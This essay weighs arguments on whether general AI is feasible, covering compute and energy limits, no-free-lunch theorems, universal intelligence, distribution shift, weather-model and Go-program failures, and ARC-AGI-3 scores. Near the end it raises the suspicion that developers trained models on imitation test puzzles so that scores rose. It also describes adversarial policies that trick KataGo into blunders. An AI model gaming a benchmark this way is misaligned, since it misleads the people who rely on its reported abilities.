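| 2024 | 0.6 | 386,000 | 1,600 |
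| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,700,000 | 1,100 |

The energy needed for a given amount of computing thus fell by about 40 per cent in two years. This is hard to reconcile with Dettmers's statement that GPUs would no longer improve meaningfully, though it does not refute him outright. He was writing about performance per dollar, and a chip can save electricity without being cheap. Some of the gain may also have come from the one-off improvements he lists. Google's chips are also hard to reconcile with his statement. Their shipments rose by about 65 per cent between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the total computing power shipped doubled, which Epoch AI's *Our latest work* attributes to a shift to more powerful chips.

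The supply of chips is still growing quickly, though more slowly than during the rush after ChatGPT's release. The computing power that manufacturers add each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, compared with roughly six in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Supply is very uneven. One of the largest Chinese sites, which uses Huawei's chips, has only 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

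Electricity has not been a hard limit so far either. All the world's AI computing draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State, whereas the brains of 8 billion people draw 160 gigawatts. Getting permission to build is the more immediate difficulty. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, reported in November 2026 that American data-centre construction for 2027 was largely settled. It was less sure about 2028, because opposition to data centres had spread to both political parties and a long freeze on permits in Texas had become the biggest risk.

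AI companies may run short of money before they run short of electricity. Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4 per cent of US economic output in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share. In June, Epoch projected that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, so they would have to borrow, sell shares or use savings to keep building at that rate. In August, however, Epoch studied Anthropic's plans and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

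That could change if investors lost confidence in AI. Lower share prices would make it more expensive to raise money by selling shares, and lenders would charge more interest. This could delay the sites planned for 2028, but the limit would be investors' willingness to pay, which can change in a few months, unlike the physical limit Dettmers describes.

### Dependence on the biosphere

*Energy, Complexity, and the Singularity*, a 2017 book chapter by the philosopher Kent Peacock, criticizes the inventor Ray Kurzweil and others who expect an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. Peacock argues that they greatly underestimate climate change, the loss of species and technology's dependence on a healthy biosphere. He thinks humanity cannot count on hypothetical advances in AI to rescue it from its ecological problems, and would do better to encourage human ingenuity,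 which has done so before.

AI depends on energy, materials and the biosphere because chip factories need clean water, steady electricity, refined metals and thousands of specialists who don't have to spend their time finding food. Some of the research Peacock cites concerns energy return, the ratio R of the energy a source supplies to the energy people spend to get it. The share left for everything else is 1 − 1/R. People keep 95 per cent of the energy for other purposes at a return of 20, but only half at a return of 2, and research laboratories might not get priority for what remains.

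As an argument against general AI, though, this works only if environmental damage stops advanced research before anyone builds a general machine. That could happen, but the same collapse would also end work on narrow AI, new medicines and space telescopes, so it gives no reason to think that general AI is especially hard to build. Peacock's warning about relying on AI is easier to defend, because it would be reckless to rely on a machine that does not yet exist to deal with climate change, even if somebody will probably build it one day.

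### When a shortage would come too early

Limits on growth or superintelligence do not necessarily limit generality. If a machine matched a person across a very wide range of tasks on 10 kilowatts, f in the Erasi equation would be about 830. At that efficiency, outdoing all of humanity by a factor of three would take 240 trillion watts, 200 times the generating capacity of the United States in 2022, while outdoing one person by the same factor would take 30 kilowatts. Under the equation, the first machine could therefore be impossible and the second possible, and the second would already be general.

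Dettmers also thinks that human intelligence has reached a physical limit, because a pregnant woman could not digest enough food to supply both her own brain and her baby's if they were larger. That limit does not apply to machines supplied by a power station. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, an essay on the limits of biological intelligence, makes a similar reply to earlier sceptics, pointing out that brains have to fit through a birth canal, cope with small changes in temperature and acidity, and use neurons that would misfire if they were much smaller. Machines face other limits, which they might reach only after surpassing people. The essay concedes that obtaining and refining raw materials could be the main constraint on an AI trying to improve itself.

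A shortage would prevent general AI only if general AI needed more computing than people can supply before growth stops, and better methods failed to close the gap. If it required a site with 100 times New Carlisle's computing power, the industry could build one in just under four years at the rates Epoch has measured, and the site would use about 28 gigawatts. If efficiency stopped improving today, the same site would need 110 gigawatts, or 9 per cent of American generating capacity in 2022. At New Carlisle's cost per unit of computing, it would cost $3.5 trillion, roughly the annual output of France, so investors would probably stop funding it before engineers reached a technical limit. If general AI required 10,000 times New Carlisle's computing power, the site would need nine times the country's generating capacity at today's efficiency, and only far more efficient chips or methods could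 make it feasible.

Nobody knows whether either multiple is right. Some people who expect AGI soon agree with Dettmers that rapid growth cannot last. *Summary of Situational Awareness*, which condenses a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicts a slowdown around 2030. By then the largest training runs would cost about a trillion dollars, and most of the gains from computing with less precise numbers would have been used up. Aschenbrenner takes this as a reason to expect AGI during the years of fast growth, if it is coming soon at all. He and Dettmers expect similar limits on growth, but they disagree about whether general AI can be reached within them.

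Better methods can also reduce the computing a task needs. According to Epoch, the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Competition and cheaper chips account for part of this, but a 40 per cent yearly gain in computing per watt is too small to explain even a ninefold fall. These savings apply to tasks models can already do. If general AI needs an ability that nobody yet knows how to give a machine, cheaper computing will make experiments more affordable but won't guarantee that any of them work.

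## The case that general learning needs only some regularity

More computing would do little for general AI if learning could not be general. Critics who think learning cannot be general often cite the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert began publishing in 1996. According to these theorems, no learning method beats any other when their results are averaged over all possible problems. Defenders of general AI accept the mathematics but reply that a learner only has to cope with the problems this world contains, which have patterns in common.

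### Six examples out of eight

Suppose a hidden rule assigns a label, 0 or 1, to each of the eight three-bit strings, and a learner sees six of the labels.

| String | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ? | ? |

The last two labels can be 00, 01, 10 or 11, and the six examples are compatible with all four. If the four are equally likely, a learner that guesses 11 gets none, one, one or two labels right, respectively, for an average of 50 per cent. Every other guess has the same average, so a learner that studies the examples does no better than one that tosses a coin.

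Most people would notice that each known label matches the string's first bit, and would guess 11. The other answers need longer rules, such as "copy the first bit, unless all three bits are 1". Suppose shorter rules are also more likely to hold in the world, so that 11 has a probability of 70 per cent and each of the others 10 per cent. Then guessing 11 gets 0.7 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.6 labels right on average, or 80 per cent. If the probabilities of 11 and 00 were swapped, the same guess would get 20 per cent right on average.

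Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, describes the general case with a formula that amounts to

expected score = Σ P(f) × s(f),

where P(f) is the probability that the world poses problem f, and s(f) is the learner's score on it. P depends only on the world and s only on the learner, so success depends on how well they match. Wolpert does not claim that all problems are equally likely in reality. But he also warns that showing they are unequal is not enough to justify a method, because they might be unequal in a way that hurts it.

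Wolpert gives the example of a scientist who tests several methods on fresh data and then adopts the worst one. Over all possible problems, this scientist does as well as a colleague who adopts the best. Nobody would work like this, so scientists evidently assume something about the world, though he says no one has ever stated the assumption formally.

Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition under which all methods of searching for the best solution perform equally well on average across a set of problems. The problems must be equally likely, and shuffling the outcomes of any problem among its possible solutions must always produce another problem in the set. Real problems are unlikely to meet this condition. For example, if someone cut a map of Switzerland into squares and shuffled their altitudes, the result would no longer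 resemble a landscape. Walking uphill helps a climber look for the highest point in Switzerland because neighbouring places usually have similar altitudes.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tested whether real data tend to follow short rules. Their measure was Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the data. A random string of bits has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being compressible by 21 bits or more. They compressed the labels of most of their real datasets by far more than that.

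They also arranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays as images and trained neural networks designed for photographs on them. The networks learned rules that provably worked on new cases, even though the tables contained no edges or shapes. GPT-3, an early large language model, gave much higher probabilities to number sequences with short formulas, and untrained language models with random parameters also gave these sequences higher probabilities.

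This is good evidence that one learner can handle many subjects but weaker evidence that it can handle change, because the new cases came from the same datasets as the training cases.

### A measure that includes changing environments

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter turned the preference for simplicity into a definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define it informally as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their agent π repeatedly chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward. Its intelligence is

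Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ whose total reward cannot exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest description of μ. Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe counts about a thousand times as much as one that takes 20.

Deep Blue scores very badly on this measure because it plays superb chess but can do nothing in any other environment. Legg and Hutter argue that a crude program would score higher by keeping a table of which action brought the most reward after each observation, because it would learn at least a little in almost every environment.

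A computable environment can change over time. Suppose a player bets on a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time, and after 1,000 tosses the dealer swaps it for one that lands tails 90 per cent of the time. Describing this game takes a few more bits than describing a game with one coin, so it has less weight in Legg and Hutter's measure, but it is still included. The environment can also be random, as long as a program can compute the probabilities. Legg and Hutter leave out environments with no finite description, partly because most of them would contain little structure for any agent to learn.

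A high score on Legg and Hutter's measure doesn't guarantee survival. In another of their examples, a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each in turn, "Yes or no?" The player gets the note by saying yes and loses it by saying no. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player says yes, but this time the man pulls out a gun and shoots the player. Legg and Hutter still call yes the intelligent answer because it was the best choice given what the player knew. The player had no warning, unlike Gigerenzer's parent, who keeps the child out of the river after a single crocodile attack.

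### What the measure idealises

Hutter's agent AIXI gets the highest possible score on the universal intelligence measure. It considers every program that could have produced its experience so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because Kolmogorov complexity (K) is not computable. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to turn the measure into a practical test, but such a test can only approximate it.

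Even if AIXI existed, it would not be the best agent for every job. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observes that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, which would start with no information about roads. Google's driving system would drive much better than AIXI, but do worse in environments unrelated to driving.

The measure also depends on the programming language used for the descriptions. If a program of c bits can translate descriptions from one language into another, the switch lengthens them by at most c bits. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a 2016 thesis, explains why this dependence is harmless for pure prediction. An ideal predictor of a computable sequence of bits makes at most about K mistakes, so a worse language adds only a fixed number of mistakes, however long the sequence is.

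The same change can have an enormous effect on Legg and Hutter's measure, because the weights are powers of two. If a new language lengthens one description by 20 bits and leaves another unchanged, their relative weight changes by a factor of about a million. Leike and Hutter (2015) conclude in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the measure is entirely subjective.

They also prove that a badly chosen language can make AIXI misbehave drastically. For instance, the language might give great weight to a world in which leaving one's chair brings eternal punishment. AIXI would then stay in its chair, so it would never find out that this was false. Unlike a predictor, which sees the right answer after every mistake, an agent does not see what would have happened if it had acted differently.

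*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Wolpert adds that a preference for short programs is just another assumption about which problems will arise, and this seems right. Legg and Hutter made the assumption precise, but the evidence for it has to come from studies such as the one by Goldblum and colleagues.

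### Chollet and Yudkowsky

François Chollet used the no-free-lunch theorems to argue against general intelligence in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He wrote that intelligence is always specialised, with each species good at being what it is. He doubted that a newborn human brain would survive more than a few days in an octopus's body, because it is built for hands that grasp and eyes in a moving head. He also cited children who grew up in the wild without human company and, by his account, never developed human intelligence.

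Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered him passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He agreed that no mind works in every conceivable universe, but argued that some minds work in many more than others. To illustrate this, he compared four ways of predicting a series of coin tosses:

- A fixed rule always gives heads a probability of 73 per cent. It is ideal for one kind of coin and bad for most others.
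- Laplace's rule, named after the French mathematician, gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. After 150 heads and 75 tails, this is 151/227, or about 67 per cent. The rule can learn the bias of any coin.
- A person can also spot a pattern such as heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails. Laplace's rule would only learn that a third of the tosses are heads.
- Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that no computer can carry out, weighs every computable pattern by the length of its description, as AIXI does. It can learn any pattern with a description much shorter than the data.

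If the tosses are truly random, the more general methods do only slightly worse than someone who predicts 50 per cent every time. Yudkowsky concludes that generality has only a small disadvantage.

His coins don't change, and Laplace's rule predicts poorly when they do. Suppose we apply it to 1,000 tosses of the dealer's first coin, 900 of them heads, and then 100 tosses of the second, 10 of them heads. It puts the chance of heads at 911/1,102, or 83 per cent, when the true figure is 10 per cent. The flu forecaster who keeps using an old average makes the same mistake. A person would soon suspect a swap, and Solomonoff induction would detect it too, because "first one coin, then another" is also a short description. So a more general learner can use patterns in how things change.

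Yudkowsky's other example is the Moon. Evolution never prepared people for it, yet astronauts functioned there because the Moon has enough in common with the Earth. For instance, electrons have the same charge, and past experience is still a guide to the future. He grants that people too would fail in a universe where past experience was no guide. He suspects that people at a console could learn to steer an octopus-like robot, whether or not Chollet's transplanted brain could control an octopus's body. As for the wild children, he replies that human babies nearly always grow up among people, so evolution had no reason to prepare the brain for anything else. In his view, this does not rule out designing a mind that could manage without such company.

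Yudkowsky has the stronger argument on the no-free-lunch theorems, because Chollet's argument requires a world without patterns, and ours has them. Whether a particular mind can handle an octopus's body is a question for experiment. The two sides have since moved closer. Chollet's 2019 definition, as Goldfeder and colleagues quote it, measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and he accepts that human intelligence is general in a limited sense. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recommends asking how much a mind learns rather than how much it knows. It also acknowledges that no mature theory of generality exists.

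### Whether people are general

Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, a researcher who builds robots that learn as children do, goes further than Chollet. In the interview *Intelligent behavior depends on the ecological niche* (Eppe and Oudeyer, 2021), he says that human intelligence is "not general at all". He uses "ecological niche" to mean the surroundings to which a species has adapted. Ants solve problems of extreme heat and chemistry that people handle badly, and some animals find their way by smell where eyes are useless. He therefore sees no single scale for ranking all these intelligences.

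However, the human niche he describes is unusual because its culture keeps changing. Each generation invents tools, words and games and passes them on, so children must keep learning rules that did not exist when their grandparents were young. If people are specialists in this niche, they specialise in learning new things, which is close to what defenders of general AI mean by generality.

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, call human generality an illusion. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that no brain has enough of these, so people handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems and don't notice the rest.

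People can certainly learn only a tiny fraction of all possible rules. For three yes-or-no inputs there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for giving a yes-or-no answer, but for ten inputs there are 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸. Nearly all of these are patternless lists of answers that no agent could learn except by memorising them, so a person loses little by being unable to learn them. A learner's generality depends on how many useful, regular problems it can master, which a count of all possible rules doesn't measure.

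Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a learner with finite energy must do worse the more tasks it takes on, and that the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry. A specialist probably will usually do better at its own task. But their argument divides the energy equally among tasks, which assumes that each has to be learned separately. Someone who has learned arithmetic can use it in both accounting and physics. Goldblum and colleagues point out that general-purpose neural networks have replaced many specialised methods for text and images, which is hard to explain if breadth always does more harm than good.

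A mind can also have broad abilities without being reliable. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, argues against ranking all minds on a single scale of intelligence. A very capable system may still fail at something that looks obvious, and that failure alone does not disprove its general intelligence.

### A world bigger than the agent

Any real agent is very small compared with the world. Researchers who study continual learning, in which a system never stops learning, call this the big world hypothesis. It implies that, to a small enough agent, even a world with fixed rules seems to change.

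Suppose a taxi driver can remember only 500 of a city's 10,000 streets. Whenever work takes her to a new district, she knows few of its streets and has to forget others to learn them. The city seems to her to keep changing, even though its streets stay the same.

Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, give the mathematical example of Rule 110, an endless row of black and white cells. At every step, each cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. The rule never changes and nothing happens by chance, but the agent sees only part of the row, and unseen cells keep affecting the ones it sees. Kumar and colleagues want test worlds in which an agent with perfect memory would eventually have nothing more to learn, while any agent with limited memory would always have more to learn. In the simplest such world,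 an agent needs ten times the capacity to cut its error to a tenth, and the error never reaches zero.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, treat the agent as part of the world it is trying to predict, so it can never be bigger than that world, however much computing power it gains. They prove that such an agent falls short of the best possible performance if it stops learning. This result depends partly on their choice of goal, which rewards an agent for continually finding new behaviour that it can learn to predict. In their experiments, ordinary deep networks struggled to keep doing this, which points to a weakness in current methods.

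If the hypothesis is right, whether an environment is predictable depends on the agent, and training a system once and then leaving it unchanged looks like a poor route to generality. Language models can take in new information while in use, which may make up for this in many tasks, but the amount they can take in is also limited. People face the same problem as machines, because they too are much smaller than the world.

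### What an adaptable agent must have learned

Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind have worked out what an agent must learn in order to be adaptable. In *General agents contain world models*, they consider a world with a finite number of states, where each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability P. The agent receives goals of up to n steps, such as fetching a key, opening a door and then finding an engineer. It may fail, but its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. Anyone who can question such an agent about its choices can then calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

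|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof relies on offering the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose a door sometimes sticks. The agent can aim for the door to open at most 30 times in 100 attempts, or more than 30 times. It then faces the same choice with the number raised to 31, 32 and so on. The number at which a competent agent changes its choice reveals roughly how often the door opens, so the agent's behaviour contains that information even if nobody programmed it in.

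With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 for goals of 101 steps and 0.024 for goals of 1,001 steps. Longer plans require a more accurate model, while an agent that optimizes only for the next step may need no model. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

The formula also allows such an agent to miss rare events entirely. A crocodile in the river, for example, may well have a probability of only about 0.001. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the permitted error for 101 steps is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself, so the agent could be unaware that the event ever happens and still count as general.

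The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state of the world and that the probabilities never change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the world and to agents that act partly at random, although their behaviour reveals a less accurate model.

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent which does nearly as well as possible across a large enough set of changes in the world must have learned an approximate causal model, meaning a model of what causes what. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received some treatment. If the treatment lowers fever, she may mistake a patient without a fever for a healthy one unless she knows that infection causes fever. She can't learn this from her old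 ward's records, which show only that fever and infection go together. Google Flu Trends made a similar mistake when people searched for flu because of news reports rather than illness.

This result is also limited to cases where the agent knows what has changed, its decisions do not affect the world, and the changes concern things that were already part of the situation. Richens and Everitt say that their method does not naturally cover the appearance of new variables. Applied to Savage's picnic, the theorem covers an unusually wet summer but not a closed road that nobody had thought of. Like Fjelland, they point out that records alone often cannot establish what causes what, so a learner may need experiments or further assumptions.

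Landgrebe and Smith could welcome the conclusion that adaptable agents need models, but Richens and his colleagues require only approximate models, which the agent can learn for itself. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) also notes that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment.

### How much predictability generality needs

The accounts differ in what they require to stay the same.

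| Account | What has to be regular | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| No-free-lunch theorems | The mix of problems must suit the learner | Anything that leaves this match intact |
| Legg and Hutter | The environment follows a computable law | Its behaviour, if the law includes the change |
| Yudkowsky | Past experience remains some guide to the future | The place, the task and the surface details |
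| Chollet and Oudeyer | The features to which a mind has adapted | Whatever the mind can learn within its niche |
| Big world hypothesis | Recent experience stays useful for a while | Almost everything, as the agent sees it |
| *General agents contain world models* | The effects of actions | The goals |
| Richens and Everitt | The list of variables and most causal links | The variables' values and probabilities |

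Most of these accounts require some deeper pattern to persist, such as a causal relationship or a regular way in which the environment changes, but they do not require the statistics in use to match those in training. The critics' case is strongest when "predictable" means that these statistics match. Step three of their argument, which infers that general AI is infeasible because the world is unpredictable, therefore fails unless the world also lacks these deeper patterns or machines cannot find them.

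The harder part is finding regularities before they change. It takes about 100 tosses to estimate an unknown coin's bias to within ten percentage points. If a dealer swaps coins every 20 tosses, a learner that starts afresh each time will never reach that precision. But a learner that has learned the dealer has only two coins, one that usually lands heads and one that usually lands tails, can tell which is in use after two or three tosses. The amount of change an agent can handle therefore depends on how much it has already learned about how its world changes.

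## What tests show when conditions change after training

Researchers can check whether AI depends on a predictable environment by testing a system on something that its training did not contain. If AI depends on predictability, its performance should fall on these tests.

A fall in performance after conditions change can mean different things. The method may be unable to cope with that kind of change, however long people work on it. Newer systems may be closing the gap, or the system may only have lacked experience that its developers could supply. Only the first possibility would give much support to the conclusion that general AI is infeasible.

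### Why performance may fall

The usual guarantee in machine learning, that a model will perform about as well on new data as it did in testing, does not hold under distribution shift, when the kind of data the model receives changes after training. For example, a spam filter that works well on this month's emails may do much worse next year because spammers will have changed their methods.

In 2010 the computer scientist Shai Ben-David and his colleagues proved a weaker guarantee for settings that differ. With the distance defined as in *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021), it is

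E_use(h) ≤ E_train(h) + d + λ.

E_train(h) is the share of cases that a rule h gets wrong in the setting that supplied the training data, and E_use(h) is the share it gets wrong where people use it. The distance d is the largest change between the two settings in how often two rules disagree, across all pairs of rules the learner could have chosen. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of the two error rates that any one of those rules achieves.

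The proof compares h with this best joint rule. If both do well in training, they rarely disagree there. The distance limits how much more often they can disagree in use, where the joint rule is usually right.

Fjelland's network, which recognised wolves by the snow in the picture, makes a convenient example. Suppose the learner can choose between only two rules, one based on snow and one on the animal's face, with these invented figures:

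| | Training photographs | New photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Snow rule is wrong on | 10% | 54–66% |
| Face rule is wrong on | 4% | 6% |
| The rules disagree on | 10% | 60% |

Then d is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50 and λ is 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.10. On the new photographs, the upper bound on the snow rule's error is 0.10 + 0.50 + 0.10, or 70 per cent, and its actual error is nearly that high. The bound for the face rule is 64 per cent, but that rule is wrong on only 6 per cent of the new photographs, so a high bound does not mean that a rule will fail.

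The bound is useful only if some rule does well in both settings, an assumption that *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) states explicitly. For example, "keep right" is always correct in France and always wrong in Britain, and "keep left" is the reverse. If a learner has only these two rules, λ is 1 and the bound is uninformative. If the learner also receives the country as an input, a single rule can work in both and λ falls to 0.

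The distance between two settings also depends on the learner. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) gives an example in which the distance between the same two settings is drastically different for two kinds of classifier. In practice the distance is hard to calculate because it requires searching every pair of rules, so researchers usually have to test a system in the new setting to find out how it does.

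### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Weather models allow an unusually clean test, because researchers can choose which storms to include in the training data. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses FourCastNet, a neural network that learns from a reconstruction of the world's weather between 1979 and 2015. The model predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead, then uses each prediction to calculate the next six hours, continuing for several days.

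The pressure at the centre of a tropical cyclone falls as the storm gets stronger. Sun and colleagues removed every training sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals. This removed a quarter of the training data, including roughly all the storms of Category 3 and above on the five-point hurricane scale. For comparison, they made a training set of the same size by removing data at random while keeping all the strong storms. They trained five copies of FourCastNet on each set and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, which in their data had pressures below 970 hectopascals.

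The copies of the weather model trained without strong storms could follow a growing cyclone for about a day, but once its pressure approached 988 hectopascals, they forecast almost no further strengthening. When they started from a storm stronger than any in their training, they forecast that it would weaken. In 2023 the winds of Hurricane Lee, a Category 5 storm, rose by 85 miles per hour in a day, but these copies forecast only a moderate Category 3. The smaller amount of training data does not explain these failures, because copies trained with random data removed did about as well as copies trained on the full data.

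The same copies were about as accurate as the others on ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones, so anyone who checked only the usual scores would have missed the problem. As the critics would expect, the system did well while the future resembled the past and failed when accuracy mattered most.

The results were better when Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from only one ocean, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. These copies of FourCastNet forecast that every Category 5 storm tested in that ocean would strengthen, and many of their forecasts put the pressure well below 970 hectopascals. For 3 of the 13 Pacific storms, they did about as well as copies trained on the full data. Strong storms outside the tropics remained in all the training sets and didn't help, although their pressures were just as low. Those storms get their energy from contrasts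 between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get it from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses. FourCastNet could therefore recognise a familiar mechanism in an unfamiliar place, and defenders of general learning rely on this kind of regularity.

The failure seems to come from a lack of exposure, which is not always easy to fix. If no ocean has ever had a storm of a certain strength, historical records contain no examples to train on. Sun and colleagues suggest generating such storms with physics-based models and adding them to the training data. They also expect other AI weather models to have the same limitation, because these models learn in much the same way.

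More recent models are better at forecasting strong storms of the kind included in their training data. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared several with the physics-based forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, using 178 cyclones in all. In 2025, an AI model called FGN gave a higher probability than the physics-based forecasts to the storm's actual position for about 90 per cent of the 41 storms that could be scored. But it still underestimated peak winds, which the physics-based forecasts predicted more accurately.

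Better training data seems to help with this too. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a system trained on a special cyclone database as well as general weather data. It predicted storm strength better than specialised regional models did, and has made live forecasts since June 2025. Neither study withheld strong storms from training, so neither shows that AI can forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data.

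### Go programs and a strange opponent

Game programs, unlike weather forecasting programs, can face opponents designed to defeat them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat KataGo, which plays Go better than any human. Their programs weren't good at Go, but they won more than 97 per cent of the games by luring KataGo into serious blunders. In the best-known version of the attack, KataGo builds a ring around some of its opponent's stones and fails to respond as the opponent surrounds the ring. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to win with it unaided.

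KataGo had learned from an enormous number of games against itself, but strong players rarely produce such positions, so it faced a distribution shift even though the rules of Go stayed the same. A low average error rate also gives little protection against an opponent who chooses the cases. For example, someone who knows about the snow rule can make it fail every time by photographing huskies in snow.

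Versions of KataGo trained specifically to resist the attack still had the core vulnerability. Of the failures described here, this one comes closest to being permanent, though an unsuccessful repair doesn't show that no repair exists. The results are also old and come from specialised game programs, so they are weak evidence of how broadly today's models can learn. They are still a good reason to doubt that superhuman average performance makes a system reliable in every position.

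### Games without instructions

Unlike KataGo, which had the rules built in, the player has to discover them in a test released in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small computer games, only 25 of which are public. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal, so the player has to work them out by experimenting, then use the lessons of each level in the next.

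The designers tried to limit how much prior knowledge would help by leaving out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", and by making the hidden games different from the public ones. After the easy opening levels, pressing buttons at random almost never works.

An AI's score for a level is (h/a)², where h is the number of actions a person typically takes to complete it and a is the number the AI takes. Credit for beating the human figure is limited. An AI that needs twice as many actions as a person therefore scores 25 per cent. The foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number.

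A game qualified if at least two of the ten people who tried it completed every level, and for many games at least six did. The foundation therefore says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, though a typical person might not solve them all. The human figure for each level also excludes people who did not complete it.

The best AI models scored below 1 per cent at the launch. ARC Prize's *Results* shows how quickly this changed.

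| Date in 2026 | Model | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | OpenAI | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | OpenAI | 99.95% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | OpenAI | 100.00% |

These scores come from two ways of running the test. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The alternative also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard setup and 99.9 per cent in the alternative. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that similar settings had raised an earlier model's score from 13.3 to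 38.3 per cent on the public games. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet considers such settings fair if they are open to every user and nobody developed them for this test.

Memory problems therefore caused part of the early failure, and the games' visual format may have caused another part. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated the logic of five public games in short strings of text, and people no longer needed fewer steps than the models. The text versions were only approximate, and they covered only five games. But even with the standard setup, OpenAI's score on the hidden games rose from 7.8 per cent in July to 62.7 per cent in September, so the models themselves must have improved a great deal.

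With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the human figure on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. It kept notes in a compact, algebra-like shorthand that recorded where things were, how they interacted and what to do next. In this way it built a model of each unfamiliar game and used it to plan. The designers had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI, even after AI could complete the games.

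Developers may have prepared their models for this kind of test. The foundation had warned that a company could train a model on huge numbers of imitation puzzles, and it suspected that this had happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier tests. Google's Gemini 3 had used the correct colour code for those puzzles although nobody had given it the code. If developers also trained their models on imitations of the new games, that training explains part of the rise.

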